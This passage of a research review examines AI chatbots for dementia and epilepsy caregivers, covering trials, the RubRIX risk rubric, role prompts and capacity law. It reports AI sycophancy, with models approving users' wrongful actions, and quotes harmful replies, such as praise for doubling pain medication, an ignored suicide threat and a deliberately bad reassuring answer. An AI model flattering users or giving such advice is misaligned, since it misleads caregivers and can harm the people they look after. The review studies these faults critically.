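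The reviewers' comments are more useful than their scores. The chatbot treated holding rice in the mouth without swallowing as difficult behaviour, although it can be a sign of a swallowing disorder or an infection. Some of its tips, such as written reminders, require abilities that people with moderate or severe dementia may have lost. The reviewers also found that iSupport has too little on telephone fraud and gas left on, which they considered more pressing in Taiwan. Lim and colleagues have not yet tested the system with caregivers.

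The handbook's content may not do much by itself. In Australia, a team turned a short version of iSupport into six animated films in ten languages and tested them in a randomised trial called Draw-Care. Brijnath reports in *Supporting multilingual dementia carers* that the films did not significantly reduce burden or improve mood, and that iSupport trials in India, Portugal and the United Kingdom had similar results. The Australian caregivers did rate their quality of life higher, though on a scale that covered only three of the ten languages. The films last under 17 minutes in total, which may be too little. If the LINE chatbot does better, it will probably be because it fits the material to one family's situation.

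### The PDC30 trial

The strongest evidence for any caregiver chatbot comes from a randomised trial of PDC30, the online programme that includes Cheng and Ng's chatbot. Cheng (2026), in *A Parallel-Group Randomised Waitlist-Controlled Trial*, recruited online 274 caregivers of people with dementia from 43 countries. All had been caring for at least three months, gave at least ten hours of care a week and had at least mild symptoms of depression. A computer assigned each caregiver to start at once or wait a month. The programme combined information about dementia, interactive exercises in coping skills and the chatbot, and no staff were involved in delivering it.

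| Outcome at one month | Difference from waitlist | 95% confidence interval | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (scale of 0 to 27) | −1.79 | −2.93 to −0.64 | 0.37 |
| Burden (short Zarit interview) | −1.59 | −2.69 to −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Positive gains from caring | +2.21 | 1.33 to 3.10 | 0.59 or 0.42 |
| Anxiety | No effect | | |

The last column gives Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The d for depression was 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen caregiver from the programme would be less depressed than a randomly chosen one from the waitlist about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Most researchers would call this effect small to moderate.

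Cheng gives a value of 0.59 for positive gains in a conference abstract, while Chan and colleagues take 0.42 from the journal article on the same trial. The two calculations may use different standard deviations. The figures for depression and burden match.

A waitlist group is better than no comparison group. People tend to join a trial like this when they feel particularly low, and many would feel better a month later whatever they did. That improvement happens in both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them.

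Veeva's *Positive dementia caregiving clinical trial of an online training program* records that the trial was open label, so everyone knew whether they had the programme. Every outcome was a questionnaire that caregivers filled in about themselves. Caregivers who receive help may report feeling better partly because they expect to, and those told to wait may put off looking for help elsewhere and do worse than they would have outside the trial. Both effects would make the programme look better than it is.

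Cheng points out that the gap between the groups mostly closed once the waitlisted caregivers got access. This would happen if the programme works, but also if caregivers reported improvement because they expected it. Both groups kept their gains until the third month, but by then there was no untreated group to compare them with. The British START course, taught by people, showed a benefit over usual care for six years.

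Missing data are another weakness. Cheng's *Multiple Therapeutic Mechanisms for a Self-Guided Online Psychoeducation Intervention* (2026) reports that 43 of the 274 caregivers provided no data after the first questionnaire. The trial also excluded anyone whose relative lived in an institution.

Participants found the chatbot the most helpful part of PDC30, but its own contribution is unknown because no group received the programme without it. In their review, Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet compared a language-model system with usual care in a trial of adequate size, even though PDC30's chatbot runs on GPT-4o. They also planned to exclude any programme in which the chatbot's effect could not be isolated, so it is hard to understand why they included PDC30. One of the three reviewers, Peter Ng, helped to develop PDC30. The reviewers are still critical of the field as a whole.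 They cover eight randomised trials, mostly of robots and other systems for people with dementia, and rate none of the results as being at low risk of bias.

PDC30 probably improves caregivers' mood a little in the short run, by somewhat less than the published figures. Its result for burden needs to be replicated, because pooled trials of earlier online programmes found almost no effect on burden.

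Cheng's follow-up analysis found that PDC30 lowered depression partly by making caregivers more confident that they could control upsetting thoughts, and partly by encouraging them to look for something positive in their situation. Greater confidence in handling difficult behaviour accounted for a small part of the fall in burden. Confidence in finding someone to take over for a while did not change. The programme therefore seems to work mainly by changing how caregivers think about their circumstances. That is useful, but Ana could finish it feeling better without any change in Ruth's nights.

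### Smaller studies and a cohort

*A Co-Designed and Bilingual WhatsApp-Based Chatbot Intervention (PflegeBot) for Informal Caregivers* (Gencer, Mena and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that had no control group and aimed only to test whether the service was practical. Of 102 caregivers who completed the first survey, 67 began receiving messages and 34 to 36 supplied scores for each health measure at the end. Stress, depression and loneliness fell slightly, while burden rose by 0.81 points on a 16-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 1.63). The confidence intervals for all these changes include zero. Burden might have risen because relatives got sicker, because caregivers became more aware of their own strain, or by chance, and without a control group there is no way to tell which.

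Users rated PflegeBot very easy to use, at 82 out of 100 on average, but of the 45 who said whether they had tried looking up information in it, only 1 had. Several complained about the timing or number of messages. The study is useful partly because 60% of the caregivers were looking after someone without dementia, which is unusual in this literature.

The CareHeroes pilot was even smaller. *An Evidence-Based IT Program With Chatbot to Support Caregiving and Clinical Care* (2024) reports that 21 caregivers enrolled and that depression scores had fallen at three months among the 13 who remained in the analysis (p = 0.03). The researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks only for improvement. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The pilot also had no control group, so it is evidence that clinics can introduce such an app, but it provides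 very little evidence about whether the app helps.

Shi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design*, built a chatbot called Carey on GPT-4o and interviewed 16 dementia caregivers after each had tried it on eight situations, including burnout, family tension and a relative's disruptive behaviour. They did not try to measure whether Carey helped anyone. The caregivers liked its speed and non-judgemental tone, but worried about impersonal advice, about whether to trust the information and about relying on it too much for comfort. Most came from online dementia communities, so they were probably more at ease with technology than most caregivers.

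*Large language model–assisted support among caregivers of patients with epilepsy* (Lin, Gao and Dong, 2026), the largest study of a general assistant, followed 296 caregivers at a hospital in Changchun, China, for three months. About half had used the Chinese assistant DeepSeek for help with caring. Zarit burden scores fell by 8.2 points among users and 5.9 among non-users. Adjusted for the caregivers' and patients' characteristics, the difference was 2.24 points out of 88 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 3.93).

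This is weak evidence that DeepSeek caused the difference. The caregivers chose for themselves whether to use it, and those who did may have sought all kinds of help more actively. The group that didn't use it also showed most of the same improvement. Among users, those who spent more time with DeepSeek were no less burdened at three months than those who spent less. Lin and colleagues suggest that the quality of the conversations may matter more than the quantity. That is possible, but they did not review DeepSeek's replies. Even at face value, 2.24 points is about a third of the 6.4 that separated education plus training from education alone in the large analysis of dementia programmes.

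### What the studies recorded about care recipients

The table lists what the researchers measured in the caregiver and what they recorded about the care recipient after the study began.

| Study | System | Design and size | Measured in caregivers | Recorded about care recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng | PDC30 programme | Randomised, waitlist; 274 caregivers | Depression, anxiety, burden, positive gains | Nothing |
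| Cheng and Ng | PDC30 chatbot alone | Two weeks' use, no control; 21 caregivers | Frequency of use, helpfulness, satisfaction | Nothing |
| Gencer and colleagues | PflegeBot | Before and after, no control; 102 caregivers | Usability, satisfaction, stress, burden, depression, loneliness | Nothing |
| *An Evidence-Based IT Program With Chatbot to Support Caregiving and Clinical Care* | CareHeroes | Before and after, no control; 21 caregivers | Depression, anxiety, burden, knowledge of dementia, communication with clinicians | Symptoms and daily functioning, entered by the caregiver |
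| Lin and colleagues | DeepSeek | Cohort, not randomised; 296 caregivers | Burden, anxiety, depression, stress, social support, quality of life, confidence | Nothing |
| Shi and colleagues | Carey | Interviews; 16 caregivers | Opinions of the chatbot | Nothing |
| Lim and colleagues | iSupport chatbot on LINE | Expert review; 4 reviewers | Nothing (reviewers rated the replies) | Nothing |

Only one study in seven followed the care recipients. The PDC30 trial left them out from the start, since all the outcomes in its registration, which Syfrah reproduces, concern the caregiver. Lin and colleagues asked about seizures when caregivers joined but did not report them again at the end, although a change in seizure frequency would have mattered to both the caregiver and the care recipient. The PflegeBot study likewise recorded the care recipient's age, dementia status and living arrangements only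 once, as background.

CareHeroes is the partial exception because it was designed to send information from caregivers to doctors. A daughter could log her mother's symptoms between appointments, and the clinic could follow them over time. That might well improve the mother's treatment. But the pilot's published results concern the caregivers, and the mother had no obvious way to give her own view through the app. Of its 32 planned functions, 17 were for caregivers, 5 for clinicians and 9 for security, leaving at most one for the person with dementia.

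Consent followed the same pattern in the PflegeBot, CareHeroes and epilepsy studies. The caregivers gave consent, and none of the three papers mentions asking the care recipients, although the caregivers used the systems for help in looking after them. Ethics committees usually require consent from the people a study enrols, who here were the caregivers. The epilepsy patients had a median age of 24, and many could presumably have said whether they minded.

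The gap has practical causes. A team that recruits caregivers over the internet in 43 countries can't easily visit their parents, and a month may be too short for a chatbot to change anything in a care recipient's life. Asking caregivers to rate their relatives would be easy, but those ratings would be less reliable than the separate ones researchers made in the NIDUS-Family trial.

The gap matters because helping the caregiver may do little for the care recipient, as in the START trial. A chatbot could also benefit mainly the caregiver, or it could leave the care recipient worse off, for instance by making a caregiver more comfortable with a restriction that her mother hates. None of the studies in the table could have detected that.

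Two further trials probably won't settle the matter soon. Taipei Medical University's *Effectiveness of a Small Language Model Chatbot on Dementia Education* describes a randomised trial that aims to improve caregivers' knowledge, attitudes, confidence and wellbeing. It is scheduled to finish in July 2026. In Hong Kong, *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* describes a pilot trial in which nurses and a language model help relatives of nursing-home residents plan the residents' future care, including end-of-life care. The researchers expect to publish the results in September 2028.

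## How assistants answer caregivers and where the answers go wrong

The chatbot trials measured how caregivers felt after using a system, which is weak evidence about the quality of its answers. A caregiver can feel better after a reply that fails to warn about a dangerous dose of painkillers. Other researchers have put caregivers' questions to assistants and graded the replies.

### The RubRIX marking scheme

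The most detailed marking scheme is the Rubric-based Risk Index (*RubRIX*; Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers developed it with two clinicians, one of whom works with people who have dementia and their caregivers. They put 152 caregiving questions to language models, noted by hand whatever seemed risky in the replies, and grouped the problems under five headings, which cover 29 yes-or-no questions in all. They then linked each heading to the ethics of care, a moral theory about dependence and responsibility.

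| Heading | Questions | Examples of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 4 | Missing signs that the caregiver may harm herself, or signs of neglect |
| Bias and stigma | 6 | Comparing a person with dementia to a child |
| Information inaccuracy | 7 | Giving a wrong dose, inventing a support group |
| Uncritical affirmation | 5 | Agreeing that a caregiver should never take a break |
| Epistemic arrogance | 7 | Announcing a diagnosis, failing to refer a medical worry to a doctor |

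The RubRIX score is the number of questions answered "yes, this fault is present", divided by 29. A score of 0 means the marker found no faults.

In one test, a caregiver described an elderly father with a back injury who was hostile and had suggested that he "wanted to kill himself". The first answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini praised the idea of doubling his pain medication, described three kinds of catheter and ignored the suicide threat. A marker might flag three of the 29 questions because the answer missed a sign of danger to the patient, left out a critical warning about the medication and did not refer a safety concern to a professional. The score would then be 3/29, or about 0.10.

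The score counts every fault equally. An answer whose only fault was ignoring the suicide threat would score 1/29, or 0.034, the same as one whose only fault was assuming the caregiver was a woman. The answer that ignored the threat would also score better than the average first answer from any model Goel and colleagues tested.

The questions cover the caregiver's interests more fully than the care recipient's. Several address harm to the care recipient or demeaning language about her, but none covers whether the answer considers what she wants. Most examples under uncritical affirmation are beliefs that hurt the caregiver, such as the belief that asking for help means failing. An accurate, cautious and polite answer about moving a mother out of her house against her will could get a perfect score.

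### Marking and revising the answers

Goel and colleagues gave six models 20,338 posts to answer. About half the posts came from ALZConnected, a forum run by the Alzheimer's Association, and the rest from a Reddit forum for caregivers of all kinds. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and four smaller ones: Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3-4B and the medical models Medichat and MedAlpaca. Another model, GPT-5-nano, marked each answer on all 29 questions, quoted evidence for the faults it found and recommended improvements. The original model then used this feedback to revise its answer.

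The assistants' first answers averaged 1.2 to 3.6 faults, depending on the model and the forum. Goel and colleagues report that one revision reduced the fault scores by 45 to 98%. GPT-4o-mini's average score on the dementia posts fell from 0.0434 to 0.0011, or from about 1.3 faults per answer to one in every 31 answers. The reported range omits two smaller reductions on the general caregiving posts, 36% for Qwen and 25% for Medichat. The weaker models had particular trouble with inattention on those posts. A second revision made no reliable difference for GPT-4o-mini or Claude.

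The true improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because GPT-5-nano told each model what to fix and then scored the revision. An answer revised to follow its feedback can score higher without being much better. Clinicians who compared 50 first answers with their revisions found "modest yet consistent" improvements in tone and in acknowledging distress, but also errors that the revisions had kept or introduced. One revised answer from MedAlpaca recommended getting a care-home resident more privileges through a "sunshine list", which may not exist.

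The marking is only fairly reliable. Three of the researchers reviewed GPT-5-nano's verdicts on 150 answers and together accepted 133 of them (89%). They saw each verdict before judging it, so they might have agreed less often if they had marked the answers independently. Because they rejected about one verdict in nine, the marking can't establish a fault rate as low as one in 31 answers.

Revision still seems worth building into an assistant. GPT-4o-mini's second answer to the question about the injured father treated the suicide threat as serious, advised whom to contact if he repeated it, and warned against doubling the dose without medical guidance. Revision is also inexpensive, since the commercial models cost about $1,800 for the whole experiment.

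### Informing, coaching, relating and listening

A developer can set up the same model as an adviser or as a listener. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, tested whether this choice affects risk. They gave 5,000 posts about dementia care to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma, a small medical model, with instructions for one of four roles:

- Inform explains the relevant evidence and briefly acknowledges the caregiver's distress.
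- Coach judges how urgent the problem is and gives concrete next steps.
- Relate offers validation and reassurance, and refers to experiences that caregivers share.
- Listen reflects the caregiver's feelings back to her and encourages her to go on thinking, without directing her.

For comparison, each model also answered without a role and, separately, summarised three passages retrieved from a library of dementia information. The models received the same passages when playing the four roles but not when answering without a role, so the passages may partly explain any difference between those answers.

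GPT-5-nano again did the marking. The risk scores in the table are for posts that sought both information and emotional support. Each is an average across the five headings, so the scores can't be compared directly with those in the first RubRIX study. The last row gives people's overall ratings across all the models.

| | No role | Summary only | Inform | Coach | Relate | Listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
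| Risk, GPT-4o-mini | 0.051 | 0.076 | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.072 | 0.097 |
| Risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.205 | 0.219 | 0.148 | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| Rating (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.59 | 3.10 |

The two risk rows show nearly opposite patterns. Coaching doubled GPT-4o-mini's risk score but lowered Llama's by about a quarter. Listening nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's score and cut Llama's by 60%. The risk of a role depends on the model, so a developer would have to test each role with the model that will play it.

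A group of 125 people recruited through Prolific, an online panel, rated the answers on seven qualities, including helpfulness, trustworthiness and emotional support. Coach had the highest overall rating and Listen by far the lowest. The gap was widest for useful information, where Coach scored 4.00 and Listen 2.50. However, with GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma, the Coach role carried more risk than giving the model no role.

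The researchers suggest that confident answers seem more competent because they prescribe an action and leave out hedges. This is plausible, since someone whose father has just wandered off wants to know what to do, and a reply that only mirrors her worry is of little use. But part of the conflict comes from how RubRIX defines risk. It penalises answers that use too few words such as "might" or don't mention a chatbot's limits, so it can mark down a direct answer even when the advice is right.

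The conflict between popularity and safety is also less general than the researchers imply. Inform was almost as popular as Coach, and on the posts in the table it carried less risk than assigning no role for both Llama and MedGemma. Listen raised the risk for GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma, and raters disliked it. Coach's lead over no role was only 0.13 points. The raters came from a general panel and were reading about someone else's problem, so caregivers might have judged differently.

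In message (a), Ana says she is exhausted and shouted at Ruth, but she asks for nothing. On posts that sought only emotional support, Llama and MedGemma had lower risk scores with the Relate role than with no role, while GPT-4o-mini showed no reliable difference. Relate was also rated highest of all the roles for understanding emotions. These results are some reason to start a reply to Ana with her feelings, but not to limit the reply to them.

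### Answers from peers, physicians and ChatGPT

*One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 85 questions that caregivers had posted on ALZConnected in 2023. The answers came from other caregivers on the forum, four physicians, ChatGPT running GPT-4, and CareGPT, a version of GPT-4 that first retrieved similar forum discussions. The comparison used 28 measures, such as length, formality and the amount of caring language.

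ChatGPT's answers were about 180 words longer than the physicians' but contained about as much concrete information. On that measure, ChatGPT scored above 0.92 out of 1, the physicians 0.93 and the peers 0.69. On a measure of empathy and encouragement, ChatGPT scored 0.88 and the peers 0.60. The peers wrote more about their own recent experience and covered a wider range of problems, including money and the law. One peer asked whether the caregiver had a financial power of attorney, which a person asking about symptoms might not think to mention.

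CareGPT's answers were almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT's, even though 83% of the forum posts it retrieved were relevant in a sample that reviewers checked. Giving a model caregivers' stories evidently doesn't make it answer like a caregiver, at least with this method.

The empathy scores do not show that ChatGPT comforts people better. Another model, Llama 3.3, assigned them, and Ni and colleagues checked its scoring against human ratings on only 15 of the questions. A stock opening such as "I'm sorry you're going through this" can earn a high score. The researchers also told ChatGPT, CareGPT and the physicians to imagine sitting in an office with the caregiver and to be empathetic and accurate, whereas the peers had written what they wanted. None of the 28 measures tests whether the advice was correct, and no caregiver rated the answers.

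Experience doesn't guarantee advice that suits the care recipient, either. One peer recommended putting locks high on the doors because it was the only way they had been able to get any sleep.

In *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), ten professionals and two caregivers rated ChatGPT-4o's replies to 32 questions about early dementia. Some replies came from the ordinary version and others from a version given extra caregiving material, based on 90 questions and answers prepared by outreach workers and a nurse practitioner. The raters did not know which version had produced each reply. They rated the enhanced replies as more relevant and easier to act on, for example because they included telephone numbers. Ratings for accuracy and safety did not differ significantly. The effect on satisfaction is unclear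 because the paper reports a significant improvement, but the average fell from 5.44 to 4.58 out of 7.

One rater, a physician, pointed out that neither version advised caregivers to see their own doctor about coping, although many caregivers become anxious or depressed. General quality scores can hide such an omission. Another rater, herself a caregiver, thought the answers were too long.

### Hearing one side of a conflict

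An accurate, well-organised reply can still be wrong to take the caregiver's side. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or approve of its user when it should not. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The study counted how often a model that took a clear position approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

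On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved in 39% of cases and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models approved of their actions in 51% of cases. A third set described harmful acts such as deception and forgery, and the models approved in 47% of cases. The widely quoted figure that models affirm users "49% more often" than people appears to be the average of the first two gaps, in percentage points.

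The gap on the Reddit posts somewhat overstates the difference between models and people. The researchers selected posts with a human approval rate of 0%, so any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum would have approved more often. Still, 50% is a high approval rate for these posts.

Answers can be sycophantic without obvious flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

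Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects on 2,405 people in three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Among participants who wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving answer, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

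Participants still rated the sycophantic answers as better and said they were more likely to return to the model that gave them. Telling people that an answer came from an AI did not protect them. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected, which is a concern if a caregiver treats an assistant as neutral in a family quarrel.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the difference could arise because approval makes people more self-righteous, because disapproval makes them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took neutral answers as approval. The results establish that it matters which side the assistant takes, but not how much worse sycophancy is than a balanced reply or no advice.

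Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded in *Science* with a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questions the comparison with people. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argued that online comments may not represent real social life, where people are often sycophantic too, and that a less agreeable assistant might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

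In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human baseline fits a system that people use as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users expect neutrality, and judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether friends and relatives would be more or less agreeable than strangers.

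Meng's objection is reasonable about the approval rates, because Ana's realistic alternative to an assistant at midnight may be a friend who also takes her side. The objection does not affect the experiments, which randomly assigned participants to approval or disapproval. The worry about empathy is weaker, because one experiment varied warmth separately from agreement. A warm tone made no measurable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant can apparently be kind without endorsing what the user did.

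### What carries over to caregiving

The experiments did not recruit caregivers, and their American participants averaged 38 years old. But in a caregiver's conversation, as in the conflicts they discussed, the assistant hears only one person's account. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. That omission could do more damage in caregiving. A girlfriend who learns of a two-year deception can object, but Ruth may not remember what happened, may be unable to explain it, or may have nobody to tell except Ana.

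In an example from the RubRIX study, a family wanted to move a father with late-stage dementia, who lived alone, into assisted living against his wishes. Claude Sonnet 4's first answer called this the right decision "regardless of his stated preferences" and gave instructions for carrying it out. The move may well have been necessary, but the model had only the family's description to go on. The revised answer acknowledged that his preferences might conflict with his safety and suggested a professional assessment.

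A general rule against reassurance would be a mistake, though. The Reddit posts came from people whom others had judged to be at fault, while a caregiver may blame herself for something harmless. A daughter who feels guilty about hiring a sitter for one afternoon a week has done nothing wrong, and an assistant is right to tell her so. RubRIX counts uncritical agreement with a caregiver's guilt as a fault, while Cheng and colleagues give "You did what's right for you" as an example of a sycophantic reply to someone who thinks she did something wrong. Both warnings are sensible, and which one applies depends on what the caregiver did.

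The rates of error and approval are probably out of date for the best assistants in late 2026. The studies tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and models of a similar generation, along with small models that few caregivers would choose. Factual mistakes have presumably become rarer, but sycophancy may not have, because a more capable model trained to please its users can become better at pleasing them. Sycophancy can be reduced, however. Stanford reports that even making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

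### Two answers to Ana

Here is a bad answer to Ana's message about shouting at Ruth:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. Please don't feel guilty! Every caregiver loses their temper, and your mother won't even remember it tomorrow. You're doing an amazing job, and anyone in your position would have done the same. You deserve some time for yourself this week, even if it's just a warm bath.

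A better answer would be:

> You sound worn out, and being this tired isn't a failing. The shouting may have frightened your mother, though, even if she can't tell you so. When you're both calm, you could sit with her for a few minutes and tell her you're sorry. How does she seem today? Has it ever gone further than shouting, or have you worried that it might? If so, I think you should ask someone else to be with her today. Either way, I'd tell your own doctor how exhausted you are. I can also help you work out who could take over for a night this week, and what to say to them.

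The bad answer reassures Ana with claims about whether Ruth will remember the shouting and what anyone else would have done, neither of which the assistant can know from Ana's message. It mentions Ruth only as a reason not to worry. A RubRIX marker could flag four faults: missing Ana's severe exhaustion, missing a possible sign of harm to Ruth, generalising about every caregiver, and being too certain about Ruth's memory. The score would be 4/29, or 0.14.

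The better answer reassures Ana only about her tiredness and does not excuse the shouting. It considers how Ruth may have felt, asks how Ruth is now, and gives Ana something she can do for her. The most important question is whether things have gone further, because Ana's reply would show how urgently both women need help. The answer also suggests seeing a doctor, which the physician found missing from ChatGPT-4o's replies. A strict marker could still deduct a point because the answer does not mention a chatbot's limits, giving a score of 0.03.

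The better answer still depends on Ana's honesty, because the assistant cannot check her claim if she says her mother is fine. She might also prefer the bad answer. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated approving answers higher in quality, and a warm tone did not remove that preference.

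## Standards for deciding on another person's behalf

In message (b), Ana asks whether Ruth should move to a care home, which Ruth always said she would refuse. The decision may not be Ana's to make, so an assistant's list of the advantages of care homes may not settle it. If the decision is still Ruth's, she can refuse for any reason or none. Otherwise, whoever decides for her has to follow a standard, and the standards in use can lead to different decisions.

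### Capacity and authority

Law and medical ethics presume that an adult can make her own decisions, so anyone who thinks she can't has to show it. Pope notes in the lecture slides *Advance Directives* (2023) that a patient who can't make a complex decision may still be able to appoint someone to make it. Because capacity varies over time, Pope also advises restoring it where possible before anyone else decides. For example, an infection can confuse an old person for a week, and a decision about her house can usually wait that long.

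The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, turns these ideas into a test. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Others must first give her all practicable help to decide, and an unwise choice does not prove that she lacks capacity. Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* treats the four abilities separately. That matters in dementia, because forgetting is the easiest failure to notice. Ruth needs to retain the information only long enough to decide, so she may weigh the question properly even if she forgets the conversation by the next day.

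The information Ruth needs is fairly simple. She would have to understand that she would sleep at the care home, that strangers would help her wash, that Ana would visit but not live there, and what her nights would be like if she stayed. She wouldn't have to understand how the fees work.

Caring for a person who still has capacity doesn't give the caregiver authority over them. If Ruth understands the choice and refuses to move, Ana can't make her. Ana can still decide how much care she will go on giving. If she says she can't do the nights any more, Ruth's options change, but Ruth still chooses among them.

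Even if Ruth lacks capacity for this decision, Ana does not automatically become her surrogate. In England and Wales, being next of kin gives no general power to decide. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, explains that the Act lets people take certain steps in someone's care if those steps are in the person's best interests, so Ana needs no court order to help her mother dress. Most American states let close relatives make medical decisions when the patient has appointed nobody, though that power may not extend to deciding where the patient lives.

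A lasting power of attorney in England and Wales covers either property and finances or health and welfare, and only the second kind covers where a person lives. If Luis manages Ruth's money under a financial power, he may have to approve paying the care home from her savings, but that power doesn't let him choose the home. If he only has her bank card because she trusts him with it, he may have no legal power at all. Ruth might still be able to appoint one of her children as her attorney, even if she can't weigh the decision to move.

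Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, observes that decisions go smoothly when everyone agrees on who should be the surrogate and the choice seems to fit the patient's wishes and interests. The question of authority becomes pressing when relatives disagree.

### The usual order of standards

The usual order is to follow the person's own instructions if she left any, then to choose as she would have chosen (substituted judgment), and then to act in her best interests if nobody can tell what she would have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out this order and challenges it. Agnieszka Jaworska, the philosopher who wrote the entry, takes a side in the dispute over dementia.

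The argument for following a person's earlier instructions is that people control their own medical care while they have capacity and shouldn't lose that control when they lose capacity. They can leave instructions in an advance directive, which may also name a surrogate. The main difficulty is that people write directives before they know what they will face. *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (Dresser, 1986) points out that directives tend to consist of broad statements and can't take account of later information about treatment. *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients* (Dresser, 2004), a paper for the US President's Council on Bioethics, adds that relatively few patients have a directive and that most directives only name a surrogate. Some nursing homes have let relatives sign "advance directives" for residents who had already lost capacity. Dresser calls this disingenuous because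 the relatives are making the choices.

Substituted judgment extends the same respect for autonomy to people who left no instructions. The surrogate imagines that the patient is "miraculously lucid for an interval", as a New Jersey court put it in 1976, and asks what the patient would choose if she understood her condition. To answer, the surrogate relies on the patient's faith, habits, remarks and earlier decisions. Surrogates often guess wrong, and the standard is easy to apply loosely. In 1980, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed doctors to stop dialysis for Earle Spring, a conscious 78-year-old with dementia who might have lived another five years with it. His wife and son said he would have wanted to stop. According to Dresser, the court cited no clear evidence of his earlier wishes, although he had accepted dialysis while apparently competent. He sometimes physically resisted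 the treatment, but the press reported that he had told his nurses he wanted to live.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) raises the deeper objection that a guess about what someone would have chosen is not her choice, however well it fits her character. He thinks such a guess can help show what is good for her, but that only a decision she actually made in the past about her present circumstances can have the authority of autonomy.

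The best-interests standard rests on beneficence, the duty to do people good. Its advantage is that it applies to everyone, including people who have never been able to make such decisions, but someone else has to judge what is good for them. In *Conroy* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court took a narrow view, holding that without trustworthy evidence of a patient's wishes, doctors could stop life-sustaining treatment only if severe, unavoidable pain made continuing it inhumane. A dissenting judge objected that this made pain the sole measure of a person's interests. A broader version of the standard asks what a reasonable person would want. Dresser warns that this version could leave contented people untreated because their lives look undignified to healthy observers, and notes that relatives tend to underestimate an older person's quality of life.

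A good best-interests judgment can still be specific to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can't weigh complex treatments but deeply values painting or dancing. Her surrogate should ask how each treatment would affect those activities. In practice, this can look much like substituted judgment, except that the surrogate may set aside one thing she values if pursuing it would destroy the others. The example is useful outside dementia care, where many care recipients have an intellectual disability and no earlier wishes from a time when they were more capable.

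### Margo and the dispute over earlier wishes

The usual order puts the person's earlier wishes first. This suits permanently unconscious patients, who have no new wishes that could conflict with the old ones. But a person with dementia may live for years with pleasures and attachments she never foresaw.

Ronald Dworkin's best-known example, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and seemed to the student one of the happiest people he had met. Dworkin imagines that Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she then got an infection that antibiotics would cure, Dworkin thinks doctors should follow the directive and let her die.

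One of Dworkin's arguments concerns Margo's own good. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, explains that Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, from critical interests, which concern the shape and meaning of a whole life. A critical interest can outlast a person's awareness of it. For example, if a sailor wanted his wooden boat preserved, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he has died. Dworkin thinks Margo likewise still has her interest in avoiding a life with dementia, although she no longer understands it.

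The example of the sailor shows that forgotten interests can still matter, but not that they outweigh present ones. Keeping the boat deprives the sailor of nothing, because he is dead, while following the directive deprives Margo of a life that she enjoys.

Dworkin's other argument is about autonomy. In the 1986 paper, he rejects the idea that we respect people's choices because they usually know what is good for them, since a smoker who would prefer to give up still has the right to smoke. For Dworkin, the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own values, which requires control over what happens to them after they lose capacity.

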